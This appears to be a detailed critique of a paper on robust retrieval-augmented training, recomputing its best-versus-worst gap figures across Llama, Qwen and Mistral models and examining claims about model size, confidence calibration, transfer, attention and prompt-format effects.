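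They describe Δ as the benefit of sophisticated training methods, but it measures that only if the best strategy is sophisticated and the worst is simple. On average exact match, the best strategy for Llama 3 is training on top results, and the worst they count is RAAT. Llama 3's Δ of 10.92% is therefore the advantage of a simple method over a complex one. If RAAT had scored 10 points lower, Δ would have risen to 43%, and by their description, a complex method's worse performance would be a larger benefit from sophisticated training.

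A range also tends to grow with the number of methods compared, and the Llama models have one more training method than the Qwen models. The figures are also inconsistent in what counts as the worst case. The Qwen figures include golden-only training, which has the lowest average for both Qwen models, while the Llama 3 figures leave it out, although it has the lowest average there too.

Some Llama 2 entries do not follow from the scores in the same table under either rule. The next table recomputes Δ for exact match with and without golden-only training.

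| Δ, in % | Llama 2, as published | Llama 2, without golden-only | Llama 2, with golden-only | Llama 3, as published and without golden-only | Llama 3, with golden-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.19 | 12.10 | 31.17 | 14.04 | 32.85 |
| Natural Questions | 21.87 | 17.56 | 33.39 | 7.90 | 26.12 |
| WebQuestions | 48.53 | 48.53 | 59.60 | 16.94 | 16.94 |
| TriviaQA | 13.55 | 14.65 | 14.65 | 11.74 | 11.74 |
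| Average | 15.95 | 18.76 | 31.16 | 10.92 | 18.83 |

Only the WebQuestions entry for Llama 2 is reproducible. For HotpotQA, the published figures fall from 16.19% to 14.04%, but those calculated from the scores rise under both rules, from 12.10% to 14.04% or from 31.17% to 32.85%. The published TriviaQA entry of 13.55% also conflicts with the paper's headline figure of 14.65%, used in the opening example. The 13.55% entry covers more strategies, and adding strategies cannot shrink a range.

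The average Δ still falls between generations when golden-only training is either left out for both or included for both. Without it, the average drops from 18.76% to 10.92% for Llama and from 6.1% to 4.0% for Qwen. With it, the average drops from 31.16% to 18.83% for Llama and from 10.5% to 7.6% for Qwen. So despite the errors in the table, the different strategies did produce more similar scores in the newer models, but this does not by itself show that complexity became less beneficial.

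The confusion matters most for the paper's claim that careful document selection brings diminishing returns. Ding and colleagues support this claim with the gap on Natural Questions, which falls from 21.87% for Llama 2 to 7.90% for Llama 3. But the best Llama 2 strategy on that dataset is RAAT and the worst Llama 3 strategy in their calculation is V-REx, and both are special losses. Among the strategies that differ only in their choice of documents, the gap falls from 10.1% to 7.3% if golden-only training is excluded and rises from 25.0% to 26.1% if it is included.

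On average across all four datasets, the choice of documents seems to have mattered more for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. The best and worst of the five document-selection strategies, leaving out golden-only training, were 2.3 points apart for Llama 2 and 3.3 for Llama 3. The gap barely changed between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, going from 1.8 points to 1.6.

### The revised version

In October 2025 the paper was retitled *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training*, and it appeared in a proceedings volume that year. Ding and colleagues also changed at least one Llama 2 figure, raising the reported gap between the best and worst strategies on WebQuestions from 48.53% in the February version to 59.60%. The Llama 3 figure is still 16.94%.

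This requires no new scores. V-REx has the best Llama 2 score on WebQuestions, 53.96. The gap is 48.53% when measured from RetRobust's 36.33 and 59.60% when measured from golden-only training's 33.81. Llama 3's gap stays the same because unrelated documents gave its lowest score whether or not golden-only training counts. Including golden-only training makes the fall look steeper because it lowers Llama 2's worst score. The same rule would raise Llama 3's gap on HotpotQA from 14.04% to 32.85%, slightly above Llama 2's.

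The revised version also adds an experiment on RAGuard (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for fact-checking with misleading retrieved evidence, particularly in politics. Its material is closer to what a real search might return on a disputed subject than the artificial noise in most benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst strategies was 21.45% for Llama 2 7B and 1.92% for Llama 3 8B.

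This is the largest relative fall in the study, and it occurred on harder material than ordinary search results. It suggests that the choice of training method made little difference to Llama 3 on that material. But scores can be close because every method works or because none does. A developer would need the scores themselves to know whether Llama 3 resisted the misleading evidence, and would need to know which method scored highest to tell whether more complex training had ever helped.

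### Random documents are noise too

Ding and colleagues emphasize that training on randomly retrieved documents matched or beat most of the more careful strategies, and they suggest that it may be sufficient for strong models. This simple method still exposes the model to noise, because many of those passages are hard distractors. RetRobust differs mainly in drawing some passages from other questions' results, and the two methods scored within 0.7 points of each other on all four models. The result is good evidence that a carefully planned mix is unnecessary, but it provides no evidence that a model can do without noisy examples.

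Golden-only training comes closest to showing what happens without noisy training passages, because every passage it uses contains the answer. For all four models, it had the lowest average of any fine-tuned version. It scored below random-document training by 5.5 points for Llama 2, 6.9 for Llama 3, 3.2 for Qwen1.5 and 2.4 for Qwen2.5.

Part of that loss may come from the smaller training set. The "golden if available" version adds back the questions that golden-only training discards and pairs each with its top search result. None of those passages contains the answer, because these questions had no golden document among their 20 results. Adding these examples raised the average by 3.7 points for Llama 2, 4.7 for Llama 3, 2.5 for Qwen1.5 and 2.4 for Qwen2.5. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more questions from the effect of noisy passages, but it gives no sign that newer models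 have stopped benefiting from examples in which retrieval fails.

A further experiment keeps the number of training passages fixed. Ding and colleagues gave the Llama models three documents per question and replaced golden documents with randomly retrieved ones, one at a time:

| Documents in each training prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 golden | 42.01 | 45.51 |
| 2 golden, 1 random | 42.46 | 45.78 |
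| 1 golden, 2 random | 43.01 | 46.35 |
| 3 random | 43.76 | 47.01 |

Each replacement raised the average exact match of both models. Training with three random documents instead of three golden ones raised it by 1.75 points for Llama 2 and 1.50 for Llama 3. Noisier training passages thus helped both generations about equally, which suggests that the newer model still needed them.

The kind of noise used in training does matter. Training on unrelated documents instead of randomly retrieved ones lowered Llama 2's average score by 1.25 points and Llama 3's by 2.43. For Qwen, the drop was 1.13 points in the older model and 1.00 in the newer. An unrelated passage is easy to dismiss and gives the model no practice at finding an answer in the text, so a model trained only on such passages may learn to neglect its documents. Two-thirds of Llama 3's drop comes from WebQuestions, where it amounts to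 18 questions. On the other three datasets, the average drop was 0.6 points for Llama 2 and 1.1 for Llama 3. This increase is small, but the paper's conclusion would predict a decrease.

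## Model size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

All four models in the generation comparison have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it couldn't show the effect of model size. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues added eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. RetRobust is the only specialised method they tried at the new sizes, and its extra gain shows no clear decline as models get larger. Golden documents were the best training material for the smallest model but not for most of the larger ones.

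### The scores

The appendix covers two datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and four kinds of training: golden if available, top result, randomly retrieved document and RetRobust.

The next table gives exact-match scores for three of the four. The 7B and 8B models from the generation comparison fill the gaps. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is the only model of its family included.

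| | HotpotQA: golden | HotpotQA: random | HotpotQA: RetRobust | NQ: golden | NQ: random | NQ: RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.11 | 18.10 | 17.69 | 19.32 | 16.27 | 17.16 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.70 | 23.50 | 23.35 | 25.61 | 24.63 | 25.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.17 | 26.28 | 26.29 | 30.08 | 29.34 | 29.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.28 | 30.25 | 30.47 | 33.77 | 34.08 | 34.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33.68 | 33.81 | 33.96 | 35.29 | 36.09 | 35.67 |
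| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.73 | 36.75 | 37.06 | 38.86 | 39.95 | 39.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.67 | 30.94 | 31.29 | 36.50 | 38.16 | 37.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.27 | 34.90 | 36.22 | 39.23 | 40.39 | 41.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.52 | 35.98 | 36.06 | 41.35 | 43.37 | 43.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.65 | 39.91 | 40.78 | 44.80 | 43.71 | 45.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.67 | 35.52 | 35.92 | 41.52 | 43.87 | 43.19 |

The paper gives no scores for the released versions of the eight added models, so readers cannot calculate how much fine-tuning improved each one or how well it coped with noise beforehand. The size comparison can therefore test only the third claim, that the extra gain from specialised training falls.

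### Golden or random documents

Ding and colleagues conclude that golden documents are better training material for models of up to about 3 billion parameters, and that random documents are better for larger models. They suggest that small models need passages that state the answer directly, whereas larger ones can learn from messier text. They therefore consider careful document selection "less crucial" as models grow.

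The Qwen2.5 family is best for checking the effect of model size because its six models belong to one generation and span a 144-fold range in size. The table shows the score after golden training minus the score after random-document training. Llama 3 70B is in the last row because it breaks the pattern.

| Golden minus random | HotpotQA, EM | HotpotQA, F1 | NQ, EM | NQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
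| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +1.01 | +0.81 | +3.05 | +2.87 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.11 | −0.10 | +0.74 | +0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.03 | −0.38 | −0.31 | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.13 | −0.69 | −0.80 | −1.34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.02 | −0.39 | −1.09 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.74 | −0.56 | +1.09 | −0.01 |

On Natural Questions, the exact-match advantage of training with golden documents over random ones falls at every step, from 3.05 points at 0.5B to −1.09 at 72B. This is the clearest size trend in the study. The trend is less clear on HotpotQA. From 3B up, training with random documents gives slightly higher F1, but the two kinds of training are practically tied on exact match.

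For Llama 3 70B, the result depends on the metric. Random documents score 0.56 F1 points higher than golden documents on HotpotQA and tie with them on Natural Questions, as the paper's account predicts. By exact match, golden documents score higher on both datasets.

Even where the trend is clear, the choice of training documents can still matter for large models. On Natural Questions, it changed exact match by 0.74 points for Qwen2.5 3B and 1.09 points for Qwen2.5 72B, in opposite directions. Golden documents worked better for the 3B model, but a developer who therefore used them to train the 72B model would lower its score by about a point.

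The paper's measure is the relative gap in exact match between the worst and best of four kinds of training. This gap shrinks with size only among the smallest models. On Natural Questions, it is 18.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4.0% for 1.5B and 2.5% for 3B, then stays between 2.3% and 2.9% up to 72B. On HotpotQA, it falls from 8.0% at 0.5B to 0.5% at 3B, then rises to about 2% at 32B and 72B. The evidence for diminishing returns in this family therefore comes from models too small for most demanding uses.

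Much of the large gap at 0.5B comes from the poor result of training on random documents, which scored 16.27 on Natural Questions. Training on top results, the usual method and just as simple, scored 18.00. Training on golden documents scored 19.32, which is 1.3 points higher than training on top results, and it scored 0.8 points higher on HotpotQA. At 1.5B and 3B, using golden documents instead of top results gained almost nothing on Natural Questions and nothing on HotpotQA.

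Training on random documents suits the smallest model so badly perhaps because many of the documents lack the answer, so the model is rewarded for producing it from memory. A 72B model may often know the answer, but a 0.5B model has stored far fewer facts and may learn to guess instead of read. Ding and colleagues did not test this, though removing the questions that each model can't answer unaided would be an easy way to do so.

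### What RetRobust adds at each size

The paper's headline claim is about the benefit of complex methods, so the more relevant difference is between RetRobust and simple fine-tuning. Here is the exact-match score after RetRobust minus the score after random-document training:

| RetRobust minus random | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.41 | +0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.15 | +0.38 |
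| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.22 | +0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.15 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.31 | +0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.35 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | +1.32 | +1.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.87 | +2.13 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.40 | −0.68 |

The extra gain is largest in the two 70B Llamas, not in the smallest models, and in both Llama generations the larger model gained more from RetRobust than the smaller one did. The Qwen2.5 figures are all below one point, some positive and some negative. Measured by F1, the extra gain in that family declines slightly with size. Averaged over the two datasets, RetRobust leads by 0.1 to 0.5 points up to 7B and trails by 0.1 at 32B and 72B.

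Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Suppose two fine-tuned versions of a model disagree on 10% of the 8,757 test questions in Natural Questions, and neither is really better. Each disagreement is then like a coin toss, and the standard deviation of the lead is √876, or about 30 questions. That is 0.34 percentage points, so a lead of up to about 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. HotpotQA has slightly fewer questions, so its margin is slightly wider. Only five of the 22 differences in the table exceed these margins: both results for each 70B Llama, and Qwen2.5 0.5B on Natural Questions.

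The uncertainty is greater still because training also involves chance. Ding and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their results don't show how much a score would change if the same model were trained again on the same data in a different order. They also left temperature and top-p, which control how randomly a model picks its words, at each model's defaults. The same fine-tuned model could therefore score slightly differently on a second test.

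With Llama 3 70B, RetRobust beat random-document training by 2.13 points on Natural Questions. That is about 187 questions, far too many to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. But the lead seems to come from a weak result for random-document training rather than a strong one for RetRobust, and one unlucky training run could explain all of it. Going from Llama 3 8B to 70B raised the Natural Questions score by 3.45 points after golden training and 2.56 after RetRobust, but by only 0.34 after random-document training. Training Llama 3 70B on top results gave 46.05, slightly more than RetRobust's 45.84.

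Llama 2 70B is the only one of the eight added models for which RetRobust beat both simple methods on both datasets, by 0.77 to 1.32 points. This result needs care, though, because top-result and random-document training have the same exact match (40.39) and F1 (53.92) scores on Natural Questions. That would be an unlikely coincidence for two separately trained models, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

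When the retrieved passages are top results, RetRobust usually has no advantage over top-result training at any model size. It did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons among the eight added models, including all four for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B. So there is no sign of a benefit in small models that disappears in larger ones. Yoran and colleagues had also found almost no advantage on such passages.

### Size and capability

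A larger model is not always better at these tasks. After random-document training, Mistral 7B scored 43.87 on Natural Questions and Qwen2.5 32B scored 36.09, although the Qwen model is newer and more than four times as large. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also both beat Qwen2.5 72B on Natural Questions. If all the models were ranked by size, part of any apparent size effect would therefore come from differences between model families. The same problem affects measures of robustness without robust training. In *RARE* (2025), which evaluates robustness in retrieval systems, Qwen3 8B outperformed Llama 3.1 70B.

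The fine-tuning settings may also favour some models. Ding and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth throughout, though the best rate often varies with a model's size and family. A model that learned too slowly at this rate would score lower than it could, and its scores would probably differ less between the four kinds of training.

The benefit of robust training doesn't decline when the models are ordered by score instead of size, either. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B all scored between 43.3 and 43.9 on Natural Questions after random-document training, yet RetRobust changed their scores by −0.09, +2.13 and −0.68 points, respectively. Their scores after random-document training therefore don't explain why RetRobust affected them differently. A better test would measure capability independently, for example by giving each released model a golden document and checking how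 often it finds the answer.

### The special losses above 8 billion parameters

The size comparison leaves out V-REx and RAAT, the two methods that change the loss, and the paper has no results for either on a model larger than Llama 3 8B. This is the paper's most important gap because the decline between Llama 2 and Llama 3 came from V-REx alone.

Llama 2 70B would have been the obvious model to try, because comparing it with Llama 2 7B would keep the generation fixed, which the test of Llama 2 against Llama 3 could not do. On HotpotQA, V-REx raised Llama 2 7B to 34.38, about half a point below the 34.90 that Llama 2 70B reached with random documents. If V-REx teaches a weak model to do something that a strong one already does, it should add much less to the 70B model. If it added another three or four points, the decline in its benefit between generations would need a different explanation,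 such as a change in how Meta trained Llama 3.

*ReFilter* (2026) offers some evidence that elaborate designs can still help large models. It uses a gated filter to control how retrieved information enters the model, and it consistently outperformed the corresponding baseline models at both 32 and 72 billion parameters. But *ReFilter* changes the model's architecture as well as its training, so we can't infer from its success at 72B whether a special loss would also help at that size. Its lead also shows a gain beyond simple fine-tuning only if the baselines were fine-tuned on the same questions.

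## Why a stronger model might need less training: confidence, transfer and attention

Ding and colleagues offer three reasons why simple training might be enough for a strong model: it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, it transfers what it learns to new datasets, and it attends to the passage that contains the answer. Their appendix supports the first reason for the Llama pair but not for the Qwen pair. The evidence for the other two shows no clear difference between generations.

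### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Ding and colleagues measure confidence as the average probability a model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. In the table of HotpotQA results, "gap" means confidence in right answers minus confidence in wrong ones.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, right answers | 93.8 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
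| Released model, wrong answers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| *Gap, released model* | −2.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| *Gap after random-document training* | 11.9 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| *Gap after V-REx* | 12.5 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 15.8 |

The released Llama 2 was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, and Llama 3 showed the reverse. But from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5, the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers shrank on all four datasets, falling from 5.3 to 1.6 on WebQuestions. Qwen2.5 still gained less from fine-tuning than Qwen1.5 did, so a wider gap can't explain the smaller gain.

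Training still helped Llama 3 despite its better starting point, as V-REx widened its gap from 6.2 to 15.2 points. Compared with random-document training, V-REx added 2.3 points to the gap for Llama 3 but only 0.5 for Llama 2. In the Qwen pair, V-REx added more for the older model (1.9 points) than for the newer one (0.2).

Llama 2's negative gap may come from the same wordiness that probably lowered its exact-match scores. The appendix gives its confidence in right answers as 0.00 on WebQuestions, where it had no exact matches, so a correct answer in a full sentence seems to have counted as wrong. Long answers also tend to have a higher average token probability. If a model gives the two tokens of a name probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95, the average is 0.78. Adding twelve predictable tokens before the name, each with probability 0.99, raises the average to 0.96, although the model is no more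 certain of the name. Wordy answers would then be marked wrong but have high confidence scores.

#### Calibration and separation

Ding and colleagues call the gap a sign of calibration, but it is closer to a measure of separation. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence:

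ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. Separation is about order only. The usual measure is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, and 0.5 is chance.

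A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration error is close to zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), by contrast, recent open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families separated right from wrong answers well but had high calibration error.

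Llama 3 was badly calibrated by this definition. Weighting its two HotpotQA averages by its exact-match score of 23.3% gives a mean confidence of 92.8%, about 69 points above its accuracy. Calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, however the bins are drawn. The gap is about 70 points for both Qwen models. Part of it arises because exact match is strict. Average token probability also isn't meant to estimate the chance that an answer is right, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) favors AUROC for confidence scores whose scale can't be taken literally.

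The gap between two averages doesn't determine AUROC either. Suppose every right answer has a confidence of 97.5, while 90% of wrong answers have 98 and the other 10% have 31. The wrong answers then average 91.3, which reproduces Llama 3's gap exactly, but a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one only 10% of the time. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but calculating AUROC requires the confidence of each individual answer.

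#### Other evidence on confidence

Direct measurements with retrieved passages are less encouraging for newer models. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. With passages from Contriever, the retriever that Ding and colleagues used, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.62 for Qwen2.5 7B but 0.48, no better than chance, for Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than Llama 3. Adding two irrelevant passages to a golden one made stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones and raised its average. Stated confidence and token probability are different signals, so this doesn't refute the Llama 3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models can identify the answers that noise has made wrong.

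Better separation in a newer model can also have two causes. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) compared model generations on multiple-choice questions without retrieval. AUROC rose from 0.57 in Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 in Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got confidently wrong. It rose from 0.71 in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 in Opus 4.5, and the newer model was less confident about the errors that remained. Only the second change shows a model getting better at judging its own answers, and we can't tell from Ding and colleagues' averages which of the two occurred.

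Even a real separation in confidence would not by itself raise a model's score, because the tests required an answer to every question. It would help a system that withheld low-confidence answers. In the HotpotQA results, Qwen1.5 had the widest gap, 17.0, after V-REx, but its exact-match score was 26.95, compared with 28.83 after random-document training.

### Transfer to other datasets

To test the second explanation, transfer, Ding and colleagues trained each model on HotpotQA and tested it on Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. They found that random-document training matched or beat V-REx and treat this as a strength of powerful models, but the results followed the same pattern for Llama 2. Random-document training led V-REx on TriviaQA, by 69.2 to 68.3 in F1 for Llama 2 and by 71.2 to 70.8 for Llama 3, and it led on Natural Questions for both models. V-REx led on WebQuestions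 for both.

The gap between the two methods narrowed on two of the three datasets, as the paper reports. But the simple method was ahead from the start on both, and its lead shrank.

The Llama 2 result also casts doubt on what V-REx had taught that model. On HotpotQA itself, V-REx beat random-document training by 3.4 points in exact match. On the other datasets, its only lead was 0.7 points on WebQuestions, or two questions. V-REx is meant to make a model perform well under new conditions, so one would expect more of its advantage to carry over.

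The transfer results are more informative about the gain from fine-tuning. The next table compares training on the test dataset's own questions with training on HotpotQA, using random documents in both cases. It shows the gain in exact match over the released model. It omits Llama 2 because the released version scores too low to be a useful baseline.

| | Llama 3: own | Llama 3: HotpotQA | Qwen1.5: own | Qwen1.5: HotpotQA | Qwen2.5: own | Qwen2.5: HotpotQA |
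|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.3 | 4.1 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| WebQuestions | 26.3 | 1.7 | 23.0 | 3.6 | 18.3 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| *Average* | 13.8 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 2.9 |

From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5, the gain from training on a dataset's own questions fell from 11.0 to 8.6 points, while the gain that transferred from HotpotQA stayed at about 3 (by F1, it fell from 3.9 to 3.3). Most of the decline was therefore in the dataset-specific part of the gain, which includes learning how the reference answers are worded. If coping with noise is a general skill, it should be in the part that transfers, which hardly shrank.

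The contrast is largest on WebQuestions, even though both kinds of training used the same retriever. The TriviaQA result is odd in the other direction, because all four models, including Llama 2, did better on TriviaQA after training on HotpotQA than after training on TriviaQA itself.

Failed searches in the training data seem to matter for transfer too. Golden-only training on HotpotQA improved results on the other three datasets by an average of just 1.2 points for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Qwen2.5. Putting back the questions whose search had found no golden document raised both gains to just under 3 points, though the larger training set may again account for some of the increase.

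All four datasets consist of factual questions that Wikipedia can mostly answer, so this is a fairly easy kind of transfer. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) describes a harder test. Replacing the least relevant documents in each training prompt with random ones did not necessarily make the model more robust in new domains. The HotpotQA results therefore don't guarantee transfer to documents such as contracts or medical notes.

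### Attention to the right passage

The third explanation is based on a heat map of attention weights for one question. For each token that a language model processes, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens in its context. The weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from those tokens in proportion to them. Each layer has many heads, and Ding and colleagues made the heat map by averaging the weights by layer and document.

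In their example, the first document contains the answer. After V-REx, random-document or top-result training, the model's middle layers (9 to 16) focus on that document. The released model's attention does not concentrate there, and its answer is wrong. Ding and colleagues call this "direct evidence" that powerful models can learn the best attention pattern from simple training.

The picture shows how the attention weights were distributed for this question, and that three kinds of training produced similar patterns. This is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but one question can't establish what usually happens. Similar patterns after simple and special training would support the paper's explanation only if a weaker model lacked them.

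A heat map also can't show that the attention caused the answer. In experiments on earlier language-processing networks, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the later debate and conclude that causal claims need an intervention. The standard intervention is to set a head's output to zero and measure how much performance drops. The drop can understate the head's role if another head does the same job.

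*SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) checks the attention explanation more directly by measuring attention in released Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models on HotpotQA. The deeper layers gave far more attention to the sentences with the evidence than to the rest of the text, even when the answer was wrong. Released models can therefore focus on the right passage without robust training, but that focus is not enough to produce the right answer.

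They then put markers around the sentences that received the most attention and told the model these were important. On HotpotQA, F1 rose from 57.7 to 69.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74.2 to 79.0 for the 70B version. Marking the whole text instead raised the 8B model's score only to 59.0 and did not help the 70B model. The models had apparently attended to evidence that they did not fully use. This fits the idea that newer models have useful attention patterns before fine-tuning, but the gains show that those patterns left considerable room for improvement.

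Researchers also disagree about what simple fine-tuning does to attention. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues that it can disturb the attention pattern, and therefore proposes a different fine-tuning method. To settle this, one could block attention to the golden document in layers 9 to 16 and count how many answers change, over many questions and in both Llama generations.

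### More random documents in training

Ding and colleagues also ask why random documents make good training material. Replacing three golden training documents with three random ones raised F1 on every dataset, by 1.4 to 2.8 points for Llama 2 and 1.3 to 2.0 for Llama 3. (They report a gain of 4 points for Llama 2 on Natural Questions in the text, but the difference between the scores in their appendix is 1.4.) Both models also reached their best score in fewer steps when trained with random documents than with golden ones.

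Training with random documents probably works partly because it resembles the test, where some or all of the search results may lack the answer. A model that sees three golden documents in training never has to choose between a useful passage and a useless one. But this applies to both Llama 2 and Llama 3, so it can't explain why V-REx helped Llama 2 and not Llama 3.

### Noise in general training

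Ding and colleagues write in their limitations section that "the precise mechanisms behind this phenomenon remain unclear", which is a fairer summary than their conclusion that advanced models "inherently possess" the three strengths.

Another possibility is that general training already exposes newer models to noisy context. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes splitting long documents into chunks of about 8,000 tokens, having an earlier Llama 3 model write questions about randomly chosen chunks, and then training on those questions with the whole document as context. Most of the text in such a prompt is irrelevant to the question. Alibaba trained a later generation of Qwen directly on retrieval-augmented tasks, using reinforcement learning that included rewards for accurate answers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

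Neither document shows that this happened to the models in the comparison. The Llama 3 8B that Ding and colleagues tested came out three months before Meta's report and had a context window of only about 8,000 tokens, so it can't have trained on those long documents in full. Qwen3 is newer than both of the Qwen models they tested. But if general training did include noisy context, a smaller gain from later robust training would mean that the developer had already provided some of that training. A stronger model trained without such examples might still need it.

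## How prompts and answer limits can create a generation effect

A released model's score also depends on the prompt and the scoring. If a prompt suits one generation better, or an answer limit cuts off wordy replies, two generations can seem to differ in robustness when they mostly differ in how they format answers. This happened with the "power of noise", a 2024 finding that unrelated documents can make answers more accurate.

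### The original finding

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues gave models a golden document and added random passages from Wikipedia. They prompted the models to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply NO-RES if no document contained one. They capped generation at 15 tokens and ran compressed 4-bit versions of the models to save memory.

With the golden document next to the question, Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of 10,000 questions correctly. Adding one unrelated document lowered this to 48.6%, but adding 14 raised it to 58.6%. MPT 7B, from the same period, rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four unrelated documents. The benefit depended on the golden document's position. When it was farthest from the question, 14 unrelated documents cut Llama 2's score to 35.3%.

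The paper's best-known figure, a relative gain of up to 35%, comes from a more realistic test with ordinary search results. Adding 15 unrelated documents to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. Adding Reddit posts instead raised it to 27.9%, and strings of random words raised it to 26.3%, so the content of the added text can't explain the gains.

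Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a short prompt may concentrate the model's attention too much. They found that adding unrelated documents tripled the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely attention is spread, but they did not consider the question settled.

### Changing one setting at a time

Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original settings and got almost the same Llama 2 scores, 56.5% with the golden document alone and 58.7% with 14 unrelated documents added. They then switched to uncompressed models, kept the golden document next to the question and compared these settings:

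- Original: the prompt is plain text, with the five-token instruction, the NO-RES option and the 15-token limit.
- Chat template: the same prompt, wrapped in the markers that separated the user's text from the model's reply during the model's training.
- Longer limit: the chat template, with up to 100 tokens for the answer.
- Revised instruction: the template and the 100-token limit, with a prompt that still asks the model to extract the answer but drops the five-token rule and the NO-RES option.

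An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. The table gives the percentage correct.

| | Llama 2 7B: golden only | Llama 2 7B: 14 unrelated added | Llama 3 8B: golden only | Llama 3 8B: 14 unrelated added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Longer limit | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Revised instruction | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

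Unrelated documents seem to raise Llama 3's score by 53 points in the first row and to lower it by 32 in the second. In the last row, they lower each model's score by about 2 points.

### What went wrong in the answers

To explain these swings, Mazuryk and colleagues searched the wrong answers for four patterns: line breaks, NO-RES, replies that broke off early, and rows of underscores. A single answer could show several of these patterns.

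With the original prompt and only the golden document, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Of these, 98.5% were wrong. The other outputs must have been right about half the time, so the score of 14.6% mostly reflects a failure to give any answer. Adding documents made such failures less common and raised the score.

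The chat template let Llama 3 answer far more questions, but the 15-token limit often cut its replies off. One reply in the paper's examples begins "The answer can be found in Document" and uses its remaining tokens for the document's number and title. Among Llama 3's wrong answers, the share that were cut off rose from 46% with the golden document alone to 74% with 14 unrelated documents. Much of the apparent harm from noise therefore came from the answer limit cutting off longer introductions.

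Llama 2's problem was instead that it often wrote NO-RES, even when allowed 100 tokens. NO-RES appeared in 51.7% of its wrong answers to golden-only prompts, which is about 23% of all its answers. Some of these responses also attempted an answer. Asked whom the Yellow Rose of Texas was named after, the model replied "Emily Morgan" and then NO-RES. The reference answer was Emily D. West, but the golden document gives Emily Morgan as her other name, so the attempt was arguably right.

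These patterns don't explain every change. With the chat template and the short limit, Llama 2 improved from 9.1% to 22.9% as documents were added, even though the share of its wrong answers that broke off early rose from 53.6% to 68.8%, so the improvement must have had another cause.

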